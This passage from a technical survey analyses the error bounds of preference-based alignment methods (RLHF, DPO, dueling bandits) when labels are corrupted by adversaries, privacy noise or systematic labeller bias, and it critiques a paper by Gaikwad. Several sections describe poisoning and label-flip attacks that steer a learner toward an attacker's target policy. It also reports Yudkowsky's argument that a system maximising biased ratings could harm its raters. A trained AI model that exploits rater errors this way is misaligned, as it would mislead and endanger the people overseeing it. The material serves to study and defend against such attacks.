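The slope s can make this guarantee very weak. In the earlier example, people compared two good stain removers only with a useless answer. The two win rates against that answer are 0.4 percentage points apart, so altering about 0.2% of the labels would make the stain removers look equal. If people had compared them with each other, hiding the difference would have required altering 23% of the labels. The corruption floor can therefore grow exponentially with the range of rewards, as the number of labels did without corruption.

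*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* argues that Mandal and colleagues made an error in their proof for well-covered data and that their bound should include the factor 1/s. The stain example supports this objection, since some factor of this kind is unavoidable there. The July 2026 version of Mandal and colleagues' paper still lists the bound without that factor.

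When the data cover only some directions, ξ may be zero and the formula says nothing. A different argument limits the error on the comparisons that people actually made. Let v be the error in the weights and E² the average of (xᵢᵀv)² over all comparisons. Leaving out sampling error,

s · E² ≤ (1/n) · Σ over altered labels |xᵢᵀv| ≤ √ε · E,

where the second step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. So E is at most √ε/s. As a statement about E this can't be improved by more than a constant factor in general, because an adversary who concentrates on a share 2ε of the comparisons can cause errors of order one there, and E is then of order √ε.

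Ignoring constants, the change from ε to √ε raises the error from 0.01 to 0.1 at ε = 1%, and halving the error then requires cutting the corrupted share to a quarter.

Mandal and colleagues consider a harder problem, in which the adversary can also change the compared answers. They repeatedly refit the rewards to the 1 − ε share of comparisons that are most probable under the current fit, leaving out the rest. When the data cover every direction, the remaining error is of order ε · exp(√log(1/ε)), which they write as ε^(1−o(1)). The o(1) term shrinks slowly, so ignoring constants, this error is smaller than √ε only when ε is below about 1.8%. Under two weaker coverage conditions, they get ε^(1/4) and √ε. At the rate ε^(1/4), halving the error requires cutting the corrupted share by a factor of 16. Dropping improbable labels can't eliminate the remaining error, because when the adversary has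 produced a tie, none of the labels looks improbable.

Square χPO limits the influence of bad labels by using the squared error in the probability as its loss, which can't exceed 1. The usual logarithmic loss is 9.2 when a model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.0001. Zhou and colleagues prove that with the squared loss, the remaining error is of order √ε if the data cover the target policy. Their result holds for any finite class of policies that contains the right one, so it isn't limited to linear rewards, but the error bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. The result also assumes Huber's model, which is easier for the learner, and they believe that exploiting that model could reduce the error to order ε.

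*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to several agents, each with its own preferences. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. With full coverage, the error is of order ε^(1−o(1)). If the data cover only an equilibrium and deviations from it by a single agent, the error is of order √ε. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of agents.

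Nika and colleagues also explain why weaker coverage is harder to handle. A cautious learner looks for a policy that does well under every reward function the corrupted data don't rule out, but the coverage assumption holds only for the true reward function, so the learner can't reliably evaluate its policy under the others. Computing a Nash equilibrium is also intractable in general. For a weaker kind of equilibrium, they give a faster algorithm that keeps the √ε rate.

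The most recent of these works, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, starts from the same limit on the influence of one label. Reversing a label shifts the DPO gradient by an amount that depends only on how far apart the two answers' features are, so the learner can compute the shift for every pair before training. Given an upper limit K on the number of reversals, the method removes or downweights the K pairs with the largest shifts, without trying to identify the false labels. If the policy is log-linear and training stays in a bounded region, the resulting model is within a fixed distance of the one DPO would have learned from clean labels.

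In theory, removing pairs doesn't clearly improve the worst case. K reversals change the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most the sum of the K highest scores, divided by n. The paper's explicit bound for the trimmed version includes this term plus others, because removing honest pairs also causes error. Trimming helps when the removed pairs resemble the rest, so little is lost by removing them. In the experiments, it helped most when the reversals were concentrated on high-scoring pairs.

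| Work | What may be altered | Coverage | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | labels and answers, by choice | every direction | ε^(1−o(1)) |
| | | two weaker conditions | ε^(1/4) and √ε |
| *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* | labels, by choice | every direction | ε |
| | | target policy | √ε |
| Zhou and colleagues | labels, by chance | target policy | √ε |
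| Nika and colleagues, several agents | labels and answers, by choice | every direction | ε^(1−o(1)) |
| | | equilibrium and single deviations | √ε |
| *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* | K labels, by choice | all trained directions | K/n, as distance from clean DPO |

With good coverage, the upper and lower bounds nearly agree. If features have length at most 1, then ξ is at most 1/d, so ε/ξ is at least dε. It equals dε when the data cover all directions evenly. For tasks with many steps, the upper and lower bounds from Zhang and colleagues still differ in the power of H. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* conjectures that ε/ξ is the best possible rate for preference labels.

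The larger gap concerns partial coverage. If the best answer appears in a share p of the comparisons, concentrated flips produce an error floor of order ε/p, while the guarantees only limit the error to order √(ε/p). With p = 10% and ε = 0.1%, the floor is of order 0.01 and the guarantees are of order 0.1. Zhang and colleagues listed this gap as an open problem for learning from rewards. They suspected that closing it would take a new penalty for poorly covered actions, because neither of the two known penalties was tight in their simulation.

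### Privacy first or corruption first

Corruption is worse for the learner when it happens after privacy noise is added than when it happens before, even if the amounts of both are the same. In the first case, people's phones might randomly flip some labels for privacy before sending them, and an attacker might later alter labels in the database. In the second, fake accounts might submit false labels, which the phones then randomise along with everyone else's.

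If privacy comes first, a true margin g has already shrunk to (1 − 2η)g when the attacker sees the labels. Hiding it takes only that share of alterations, so an attacker who controls a share ε can hide any true margin up to

ε/(1 − 2η).

If an attacker corrupts the labels after privacy noise is added, then at privacy level ρ = 1 and ε = 5%, win rates of 61% and 39% can't be told apart. Without the noise, the same would be true only of rates between 55% and 45%. At the stricter level ρ = 0.1, altering 2.5% of the labels is enough to hide a unanimous preference. If corruption comes before the noise, the attacker can still hide only a margin of ε. The noise then shrinks the remaining margin, but more labels make up for that.

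*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* finds the same difference in its guarantees for linear rewards. With full coverage, the corruption term is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η) when privacy comes first, and the argument for a single pair shows that this factor is unavoidable. With partial coverage, the paper's guarantee has the same factor, but the paper suggests that its square root may be enough. Zhou and colleagues obtain the square root, though only for Huber's model. At ρ = 0.1, the full factor is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Both papers use an estimator that can be applied without knowing whether privacy or corruption came first. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* also reports the same difference between the two orders in experiments with GPT-2 Large.

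Central privacy avoids the problem because it adds noise only during training, after any corruption of the labels. In Zhou and colleagues' bound, the error from privacy shrinks as 1/√n and is added to the √ε error from corruption. Their algorithm for this case samples from the whole class of policies, which is impractical for large classes, so they present it as a theoretical benchmark.

### How many records an attacker needs

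A lower bound can also benefit the learner if it limits what an attacker can achieve with few records. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who can add records to a dataset but can't alter existing ones. Adding records is less efficient than altering them. If 10,000 labels on one pair split 55 to 45, an attacker can produce a tie by altering 500 of them or by adding 1,000.

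The attacker wants a DPO learner to end up close to a particular target policy. Let D be the distance between the parameters of the target and those of the reference model, t the tolerance around the target, and λ the strength of a penalty that keeps the learner near the reference model. For log-linear policies, the attacker has to add at least about

3.6 · λ · (D − t)² − (number of records already in the dataset).

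The number of records an attacker needs grows with the square of the distance they move the model, so large changes require far more records than small ones. The bound assumes the attacker knows everything about the learner and has great freedom in choosing records, so a weaker attacker would need at least as many.

The subtraction makes the bound much less useful for large datasets. With λ = 1, D = 10 and t = 1, an attacker who starts from an empty dataset needs about 290 records, but the bound is zero if there are already 290 honest ones. With 10,000 records in place, the bound stays at zero until the target is about 54 units away. The proof only shows that a dataset which leads to the target must have a certain total size, and the existing records might already point that way, so the lower bound doesn't mean that honest data make attacks easier.

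Nika and colleagues consider the restriction mild because an attacker's target usually differs a lot from the reference model. This may be right for small datasets. But the penalty has a fixed strength while the learner's total loss grows with every record, so in a large dataset the penalty provides little of the protection the bound relies on. For RLHF with a separately fitted reward function, they prove only upper bounds on the number of records an attacker needs, which give the learner no protection.

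## Adversarial labels when the learner chooses the questions

When the learner chooses its own comparisons, false labels can steer its later questions, and every poor choice along the way costs reward.

The standard model of a learner that chooses its own questions is the dueling bandit, which Yisong Yue and colleagues introduced around 2009. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one option and sees its reward. In a dueling bandit, it picks two options and sees only which one wins. Its regret, defined in the first section, adds up how far both options fall short of the best over all rounds. If the learner never improves, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. If its regret grows like √T, its average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T.

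### What the adversary sees

In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) studied an ordinary bandit problem in which the adversary has a total corruption budget C. They proved that any algorithm that is optimal on clean data must lose an amount proportional to C, even if it knows C. With preference labels, C is the budget for flipping labels, and the loss from each flip depends on when the adversary has to decide.

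In *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021), the adversary sees how every possible comparison would turn out in each round and may change some of the results before the learner picks a pair. This is called a weak adversary. Di and colleagues study a strong adversary, which acts only after seeing the chosen pair and the true label.

Suppose a website has ten answers to a common question, and an adversary wants to hide that answer 7 is the best. A weak adversary has to corrupt the comparisons with answer 7 in every round, including rounds in which the learner asks about other answers. A strong adversary corrupts them only when the learner asks about answer 7. If that is one round in five, its budget lasts five times as long. The strong adversary is also the more realistic model of dishonest voters, who see both answers before they vote.

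### The cost of learning from honest labels

Di and colleagues prove that, for every learner, some instance forces a regret of at least a constant times

(d√T + dC)/s,

where s is again the smallest slope of the link function. The theorem requires T to be at least 4d²/25 and at least dC. Its two terms come from separate constructions, both with a straight-line link function, under which a reward difference of x gives a win probability of 1/2 + x.

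The first construction needs no adversary. An option is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to at most 1, and its reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Each weight is either +Δ or −Δ, and the learner doesn't know which. In the best option, each number has size 1/√d and the same sign as its weight, so the reward is √d · Δ.

A label gives evidence about the sign of a weight only if the two options differ in the corresponding number. The cap on the squares limits these differences. Over T rounds, the squares of all the numbers the learner uses add up to at most 2T, or 2T/d for each weight if the learner divides the total evenly. Concentrating on one weight at a time would lose too much reward, because an option with one large number and many small ones is far from the best option.

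The evidence about each sign is therefore of order Δ²T/d. Di and colleagues set Δ = √(d/T)/20, small enough that the learner often still has signs wrong at the end. As in Assouad's lemma, they average over all 2^d patterns of signs, so the losses from separate weights add up. The regret is at least d√T/40 for some pattern.

With d = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is 25. A learner that always picked an option with reward 0 would have a regret of 100 on the same instance, so the bound rules out reducing that regret by more than three quarters.

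### Hiding one good option among ten

An example with ten unrelated options illustrates the corruption term. One option has a reward of 1/4 and the others have a reward of 0. The good option beats any other 75% of the time, and any two of the others are evenly matched. The adversary can replace up to C = 50 labels. Whenever the learner chooses a pair that includes the good option, the adversary replaces the label with a fair coin toss. It leaves the other labels alone because they are already coin tosses. The learner therefore sees only fair coin tosses until the good option has come up 50 times, whichever option is the good one.

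Each round involves at most two options. After dC/4 = 125 rounds, the options have appeared at most 250 times in total, so at most five of them can have appeared 50 times. If the good option is one of the other five, the labels contain no information about which one it is. The learner loses 0.5 in every round without the good option and 0.25 in every round that compares it with another. The regret is therefore of order dC, which is 500 ignoring constants.

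The adversary in this proof wastes much of its budget, because a coin toss agrees with the true label half the time. As with a fixed dataset, the adversary can hide a margin of 0.25 by reversing only a quarter of the labels, so 50 reversals can cover about 200 comparisons. A learner that asks about all ten options equally often includes the good one in every fifth round. Its labels then look like coin tosses for about 1,000 rounds, and it loses about 450. Without the adversary, it would usually find the good option within about 200 rounds.

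A smaller reward gap hardly changes this total. Halving the gap halves the margin, so the same 50 reversals last for twice as many rounds, but the learner loses half as much reward in each round.

For d = 10 and C = 50, again ignoring constants, the corruption term dC is 500 and the statistical term is 10√T, which reaches 500 after 2,500 rounds. After a million rounds, the statistical term is 10,000 and the corruption term is still 500. A fixed number of false labels therefore delays learning without creating an error floor, because it adds dC/T to the average loss per round, which shrinks toward zero as T grows. But if the adversary can reverse a share ε of all labels, C grows as εT and the loss per round stays at order dε. This floor is of the same order as the one for a fixed dataset, so choosing the questions does not remove it.

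Late labels have a similar effect. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) extends the theorem of Di and colleagues to labels that arrive after a delay. If the delay is μ rounds, the learner has no labels to guide its first μ choices, which adds a term of order dμ. The paper notes that the terms may come from different hard instances, so the theorem doesn't describe a single problem with all the difficulties. Adding the terms is still valid, because the sum of two terms is at most twice the larger one.

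### Giving less weight to unfamiliar comparisons

Di and colleagues also give an algorithm, RCDB, that matches their lower bound up to logarithms. A false label does the most damage when the learner knows little about the pair, because few other labels contradict it. RCDB therefore fits the rewards by maximum likelihood with a weight on each label:

weight = min(1, threshold/uncertainty).

Here the uncertainty measures how poorly earlier comparisons cover the difference between the two options. The weights cap the influence of each label, so C false labels can shift the estimate by at most C times the threshold, relative to its uncertainty. RCDB sets the threshold in proportion to √d/C, which keeps this shift no larger than the ordinary sampling error. The weights also reduce the influence of uncorrupted labels on unfamiliar pairs, so the learner has to ask about those pairs more often, which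 accounts for the dC term. RCDB chooses the pair with the highest total of the two options' estimated rewards and a bonus for uncertainty about their difference.

The factor 1/s appears in both bounds. For the lower bound, Di and colleagues multiply every reward by 1/s and make the link function flatter by the same factor. This leaves the label probabilities unchanged but multiplies the reward lost to each mistake by 1/s.

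With the logistic link and rewards between −B and B, 1/s is about 9.5 for B = 1 and about 22,000 for B = 5. This is too pessimistic for much of the learning process, because a learner that has made progress mostly compares good options with each other, and the logistic curve is steep where rewards are nearly equal. A second algorithm, RCDB-S, uses the estimated slope for each pair and has a regret of at most

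dB^1.5 · √T + dBC/s + d²B²(1/s² + B/s),

up to logarithms. The leading term no longer contains s, but the last term can be very large. For d = 10 and B = 1 it is about 10,000, which the leading term reaches only after a million rounds. For B = 5 it exceeds a trillion, so the guarantee is useless for any realistic number of rounds.

The corruption term still contains 1/s. Di and colleagues explain that a strong adversary can wait for rounds where the two options are far apart and the curve is nearly flat. This explains the factor in their upper bound, but their lower bound uses a linear link, so it doesn't prove that every learner must incur the factor under a logistic link. A learner might be able to avoid such pairs once it knows roughly which options are good.

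### When the adversary has to act first

Against a weak adversary, the corruption term can be much smaller. Agarwal and colleagues study k separate options, as does *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022), which reduces the dueling problem to an ordinary bandit problem. The table gives the corruption terms that Di and colleagues list for these works and for their own. The last column is calculated for ten options, 50 corruptions and a smallest gap Δ of 0.25, ignoring constants, logarithms and the slope.

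| Work | Adversary | Corruption term in the upper bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | weak | k²C/Δ | 20,000 |
| Saha and Gaillard | weak | C | 50 |
| Di and colleagues | strong | dC | 500 |

The large first figure probably comes from the method of Agarwal and colleagues, since Saha and Gaillard later removed the factor k²/Δ in the same setting. C and dC differ because of how long each adversary can hide the good option. If every round with altered results counts toward the budget, a weak adversary can hide it for only C rounds, which adds regret of order C. A strong adversary can hide it for on the order of dC rounds. The comparison isn't exact, because Saha and Gaillard measure regret in win probabilities instead of rewards.

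The factor d also appears with numerical rewards, which Di and Gu (2026) study in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. They explain how a strong adversary exploits a common technique. A learner that picks an option 1% of the time multiplies each reward it sees from that option by 100, to make up for the rounds when it picked something else. If an adversary alters rewards only in the rounds when the learner picks that option, its changes are multiplied by 100 too. Di and Gu's algorithm avoids this problem, but still has a corruption term of order dC, which matches the lower bound up to logarithms.

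Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, drop the budget and let an adversary choose the preferences in every round. They prove that the best achievable regret is of order k^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithms, so the average loss per round still goes to zero. This does not contradict the error floor, because the adversary's preferences count as the real ones here and there are no hidden true preferences behind them. Regret is measured against the option that does best on average under the adversary's preferences.

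### Not knowing the budget

RCDB needs to know C to set its threshold. If C is unknown, the learner can choose a tolerance and proceed as if C equaled it. If the true number of false labels is below the tolerance, the guarantee holds with the tolerance in place of C. If the number is higher, the guarantee is useless because it allows regret proportional to T.

A tolerance of √T doesn't change the order of the regret, because the corruption term is then d√T, like the statistical term. Over 10,000 rounds, this covers 100 corrupted labels. With d = 10 and ignoring constants and the slope, raising the tolerance to 1,000 increases the upper bound on regret from 2,000 to 11,000, even if no labels are corrupted.

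Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable for learners that don't know C. Di and colleagues cite *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which shows that if such a learner has nearly optimal regret on clean data, it can't keep its regret below order T once a strong adversary's budget exceeds a large enough multiple of √T.

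With d fixed, a nearly optimal learner can pick an option that looks bad only about √T times, because each such pick loses reward. A strong adversary can corrupt all of these comparisons, so an excellent option keeps looking bad and the learner loses about the same amount in every round. A weak adversary can't target those few rounds, and a general method called COBE can then convert an algorithm that needs to know C into one that doesn't.

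### Errors that shrink over time

Most wrong labels come from people who are careless or unsure, not from an adversary, and such people may improve with practice. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, model this with errors that shrink over time. In round t, a person perceives the reward difference with an error of at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1. (In this section ρ is not a privacy parameter.) The label is then drawn with the probability that the link function gives for the perceived difference. With ρ = 0.75 and a constant of 1, the largest permitted error is 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round one million. Over T rounds the errors can add up to order T^ρ.

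Cheng and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret of order

d · max(√T, T^ρ),

even if the learner knows ρ. If ρ is at most 1/2, the errors don't change the order of the regret. With ρ = 0.75 and a million rounds, T^ρ is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

The proof of Di and colleagues doesn't work here because it relies on changing a 75% win rate to 50%, and an error of 0.03 in the perceived reward can move a win probability only slightly. Cheng and colleagues therefore build instances whose true reward differences are so small that the permitted errors can cancel them.

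In a version with a single feature, let a be the length of an answer relative to some standard, restricted to the range from −w to w. In world 1 the reward is wa − a²/2, so the longest permitted answer is best. In world 2 it is −wa − a²/2, so the shortest is best. When people compare answers with relative lengths a and b, the difference in reward includes the term w(a − b) in world 1 and −w(a − b) in world 2, and is otherwise the same. The size of this term is at most 2w², and an error that cancels it makes the labels identical in both worlds.

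With T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.75, the permitted error in the last round is 0.1. If w² = 0.05, the cancelling error is never more than 0.1, which is within the permitted error in every round. Whatever the learner picks, it loses at least 0.05 per round on average over the two worlds, or at least 500 in total. This bound is half of T^ρ and five times √T.

The decay helps so little because this construction never uses more than the last round's allowance in any round. Using that much in every round adds up to T^ρ, which is already a fraction ρ of the total the model permits.

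The factor d is less well supported than the growth with T. In the proof by Cheng and colleagues, the error cancels the contribution of one coordinate at a time. But each round has only one error, so hiding all d coordinates at once would require it to cancel the sum of their contributions, which can exceed the permitted size by a factor that grows with d. The argument with one feature avoids this problem, so it supports the order T^ρ, but the factor d seems to need another argument.

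Cheng and colleagues say only that their result "hints" that learning from imperfect people may be no easier than learning from an adversary. Their bound has the same order as the earlier ones for arbitrary corruption, but those are for separate options or linear rewards, while theirs is for a continuous range of options and strongly concave rewards, which curve downward around a single best option. A second result also covers linear rewards, but in both results the errors shift perceived rewards instead of reversing labels. They leave open whether arbitrary corruption would force a higher regret in their setting. If it would, imperfect people would be easier to learn from than an adversary.

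Another reason for caution is that the lower bound limits the size of people's errors but lets them point in whatever direction does the most harm. It therefore shows that learning can be hard even if the errors shrink. If the errors had no consistent direction, they would partly cancel out.

When ρ is known, Cheng and colleagues give an algorithm, RoSMID, whose regret matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. It adjusts its choice a little after each label and takes smaller steps when ρ is larger. In simulations with five features and 100,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than T^ρ for ρ from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1.

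If ρ is unknown and the errors need not shrink, smaller steps let RoSMID tolerate more error but can increase its regret on clean data. With steps of order T^(−q), where q is at least 1/2 and below 1, its regret stays below order T as long as the errors add up to less than about T^((1+q)/2). But on some clean instances its regret is at least order T^q. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, raising q from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the tolerated total from about 32,000 to 178,000, and the regret on those clean instances from at least 1,000 to at least about 32,000.

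### When the worst outcomes matter most

Average reward can hide rare disasters, so some learners instead try to improve the average over the worst share β of outcomes, for example the worst 5%. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study this objective with a strong adversary. In each of T episodes, the learner carries out a sequence of actions, and a person compares the result with a fixed reference. The adversary may reverse at most C of these labels. Using weights like those in RCDB, Ni and Lai prove that the regret is at most of order

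(d/s) · √(T/β) + dC/(sβ),

up to logarithms and smaller terms, if the learner knows how its actions affect what happens next.

At β = 0.01, the statistical term is 10 times as large as for average reward, and the corruption term is 100 times as large. The objective can multiply the importance of a bad outcome by up to 1/β, but these multipliers average 1 over all outcomes. Random errors fall on ordinary and bad outcomes alike, whereas an adversary can choose to reverse the comparisons that matter for the worst ones. Since this is an upper bound, it doesn't show that the full factor of 1/β is unavoidable.

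Ni and Lai tested the method on a small artificial task with 6,000 episodes, 20 reversed labels and β = 0.2. Its average regret was 2,603 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version without the weights. Both versions allowed for corruption. A third version, which ignored corruption, sometimes had lower regret than the other two because it explored less. With 80 reversals, however, its estimated range for the rewards failed to contain the true rewards throughout the run in all ten trials.

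## Systematic bias on some inputs: does it require exponentially many labels?

Labellers can be systematically biased without any adversary, for example by preferring confident answers about tax law, and collecting more labels only reinforces the mistake. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, claims that learning under such bias takes exponentially many labels. However, the paper's bound requires only a moderate number, and no number is enough for the kind of bias the paper describes in words.

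### Regular errors and random noise

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the problem in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Item 20 says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns perfectly from their ratings also learns these errors, and Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly maximising such ratings would kill the raters. The argument for this item is not obvious, and the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* opens with a confused reader of the list asking for an explanation.

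Neural networks have learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct digit stayed slightly more common than any single wrong one. In tests where the most common wrong digit was as common as the right one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%, the same as guessing at random between the two.

With two options, the correct answer is the more common label only if labellers choose it more than half the time. The reply therefore covers only inputs where most labels are right. Yudkowsky's argument concerns inputs where most labels are wrong, and on those a learner that fits its labels well learns the wrong answer.

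Regular errors are also worse than scattered ones because a hypothesis class shares information between inputs. Suppose labellers are usually wrong on five of the 100 prompt types from earlier, with no pattern to which five. If a learner has one parameter for all types, the correct labels on the other 95 will outweigh these errors. But if labellers go wrong whenever one answer sounds more confident, a learner that can represent confidence will learn this rule from few labels and apply it to prompts that nobody has labelled. The problem with regular errors is therefore that the learner generalizes them, rather than that it learns slowly.

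Bounds on the number of labels can't show whether the outcome would be lethal, since that depends on how much the errors reduce reward and on what the system can do. Yudkowsky's claim is also weaker than an impossibility theorem. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he does not consider any of the listed difficulties impossible to solve, given a century and unlimited retries.

### The argument for a bound

Gaikwad turns the concern about biased labels into a theorem with the two-point method. The argument has four steps.

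1. A share α of inputs is biased. There are two possible worlds, with reward functions that differ only on those inputs. On all other inputs, the labels have the same distribution in both worlds and so can't help to tell them apart.
2. On biased inputs, the labels lean one way in one world and the other way in the other, with margin g. Each such label has a KL divergence of κ between the worlds, which is 0.081 at g = 0.1.
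3. Inputs arrive at random, so n labels include αn from biased inputs on average, and the total divergence is nακ.
4. For every learner, the chance of choosing the wrong world's policy is therefore at least ¼ · exp(−nακ) in one of the two worlds.

If γ is the reward at stake in this choice, then

reward gap ≥ (γ/4) · exp(−nακ).

The fourth step follows from the other three. With α = 0.05, g = 0.1 and 1,000 labels, every learner loses at least 0.4% of γ on average in one of the worlds.

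The biased region is the same in both worlds, so the bound holds even for a learner that is told exactly where the bias is. The difficulty in this bound comes from the small number of relevant labels.

### Where the exponential is

According to the abstract, any algorithm needs "exponentially many samples exp(n*alpha*epsilon^2)", where epsilon is the margin g. This can't be a number of samples, because n in the theorem is already the number of samples. The exponential in the theorem describes how quickly the lower bound on the gap falls as n grows. Solving the bound for n gives

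n ≥ log(γ/(4 · gap)) / (ακ),

which grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy.

The abstract contrasts this with a "calibration oracle", a source that flags the inputs where labels are biased. Gaikwad says a learner with this oracle needs only about 1/(αg²) queries. The proposed method draws inputs at random, keeps those the oracle flags, and takes a majority vote of their labels. For α = 0.05 and g = 0.1, the numbers are as follows.

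| Permitted gap | Labels the bound requires | Draws the oracle method uses | Labels on flagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of γ | 226 | 2,303 | 115 |
| 1% of γ | 794 | 4,605 | 230 |
| 0.1% of γ | 1,362 | 6,908 | 345 |

The supposedly exponential requirement is smaller than the number of queries used by the method meant to avoid it. Reducing the permitted gap by a factor of ten adds only 568 labels to the bound. Since κ is close to 8g², the totals in both columns are proportional to 1/(αg²), apart from the logarithm. Biased inputs that are ten times rarer therefore require ten times as many labels, and a margin ten times smaller requires about 100 times as many, which is polynomial rather than exponential growth.

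A flag can still reduce the number of labels needed. If the learner sees the flag before requesting a label, it can skip unflagged inputs and needs only 230 labels instead of 4,605. The reduction is a factor of 1/α, which is 20 here.

### Claims that changed between versions

Gaikwad posted the paper on 4 September 2025 and revised versions on 10 and 15 September. The abstract quoted above is from the last version. The claims in the earlier versions are different.

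One of these papers describes itself as a perspective and not "a definitive impossibility theorem". Its main claim is that the average amount by which the learned reward overrates a model's answers grows without limit, in proportion to how hard training pushes the model toward high reward. But the paper's formal section restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, so the overrating can't exceed 1. The proof also assumes that training is gentle and that answers with high learned rewards already tend to be overrated. Label noise enters the bound with a minus sign, so noisier labels weaken the bound, although the paper lists noise among the causes of the problem.

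The other earlier version has the two worlds and claims that, with few enough labels, every learner loses at least γ/5 in one of them, for any share α of biased inputs up to a quarter. Here γ is measured on the biased inputs, where a wrong choice loses 2γ, so the average loss over all inputs is at most 2αγ. At α = 0.05, even a learner that is wrong on every biased input loses only γ/10, below the claimed γ/5. The last step of the proof works only if at least a fifth of all inputs are biased, which doesn't fit the paper's description of problem cases as rare.

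That version also gives ½ · exp(−KL) as a lower bound on the larger error probability. The correct factor is ¼, which the last version uses. For one label with g = 0.1, the formula with ½ gives an error rate of at least 46% in one of the worlds for every learner. But labels on biased inputs favour the worse answer 60% of the time, so a learner that always picks the answer the label doesn't favour is wrong only 40% of the time in both worlds.

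### Two worlds with the same labels

The more serious problem lies in the second step of the argument. In the last version, a label on a biased input favours the truly better answer with probability 1/2 + g in one world and 1/2 − g in the other. The better answer also changes between the worlds. For a confident and a cautious answer about tax law, this gives

confident answer better: P(label favours confident) = 1/2 + g,

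cautious answer better: P(label favours cautious) = 1/2 − g, so P(label favours confident) = 1/2 + g.

The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, but the probability that a label is correct differs, and the paper computes κ from that probability. The learner sees only which answer a label favours, not whether the label is correct, so the true divergence per label is 0. For any n, every learner therefore chooses wrongly at least half the time in one of the worlds, where it loses at least γ/2 on average. This follows from the paper's label model, although Gaikwad does not draw the conclusion. The published bound remains true, but it falls toward zero while the actual loss stays at γ/2 or more.

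There are four possible worlds to consider for the tax answers with g = 0.1.

| World | Better answer | Labellers are usually | Labels favouring the confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | confident | right | 60% |
| B | cautious | wrong | 60% |
| C | cautious | right | 40% |
| D | confident | wrong | 40% |

The last version of the paper describes worlds A and B, but its formula needs a pair with different labels, such as A and C. The earlier two-world version uses B and D, where most labels are wrong in both. A learner given this fact can reverse every label and take a majority vote, so a finite number of labels is enough. A learner that has to allow for all four worlds can tell whether the real one is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D, but can never tell which of the two it is.

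If 5% of the inputs are about tax law, an adversary could produce the same change from 40% to 60% by altering 1% of all labels.

When labels are flipped at random under the Bradley-Terry model, a nearly even split usually means that the two answers differ little in reward. This inference fails under systematic bias. In world B, the 60% reflects how strongly the confident tone misleads labellers, not how much worse the confident answer is. If that answer leads someone to file a false tax return, the loss in reward may be very large.

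### Flags, trusted labels and the direction of bias

The calibration oracle can't distinguish worlds A and B, because it flags tax law in both, and a majority vote of the flagged labels picks the confident answer in both. The earlier version's proof that an oracle is sufficient avoids this difficulty by assuming that the bias is weaker than the labellers' true preference, so that labels on flagged inputs still tend to favour the correct answer. The lower bound in that version assumes that they tend to favour the wrong one. The two results therefore concern different kinds of labels, and the paper is wrong to present them as matching.

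Gaikwad correctly argues that closing the gap requires information that the labels don't contain. A few trusted labels would supply that information here, but knowing the location of the bias would not. Suppose a tax lawyer picks the better answer 90% of the time, and one fact about labellers, such as whether confidence misleads them, settles all the tax questions. The majority of five labels from the lawyer is then wrong less than 1% of the time, whereas a million ordinary labels leave the learner guessing. If the answer varies from one tax question to the next, each question needs its own five labels from the lawyer.

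A flag is useful alongside trusted labels because it shows which inputs to use them on. Without one, the lawyer would have to look at about 100 randomly chosen prompts to label five on tax law. Gaikwad's last version also considers an oracle that makes mistakes. If a flag catches 80% of the biased inputs and wrongly marks 10% of the others, about 30% of the flagged inputs are biased, so the lawyer would need to look at about 17 flagged prompts, rather than 100 random ones, to cover five biased ones.

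Knowing the direction of the bias helps even without trusted labels. Suppose a confident tone adds b to the reward that labellers perceive, and they choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. If the true reward difference in favour of the confident answer is Δ, the learner can estimate Δ + b from the labels. If 60% of labels favour the confident answer, Δ + b is about 0.41. If a separate study has established b, the learner can subtract it to estimate Δ.

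If the learner only knows that b lies between 0 and 1, then Δ lies between −0.59 and 0.41, and either answer may be better. By giving the confident answer about 41% of the time, the learner loses at most 0.24 on average. No learner can guarantee a smaller loss, so 0.24 is an error floor. With this limit on the bias, an error floor exists only for pairs where between 50% and 73% of the labels favour the confident answer. Below that range the cautious answer must be better, and above it the confident answer must be better.

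### When nobody knows where the bias is

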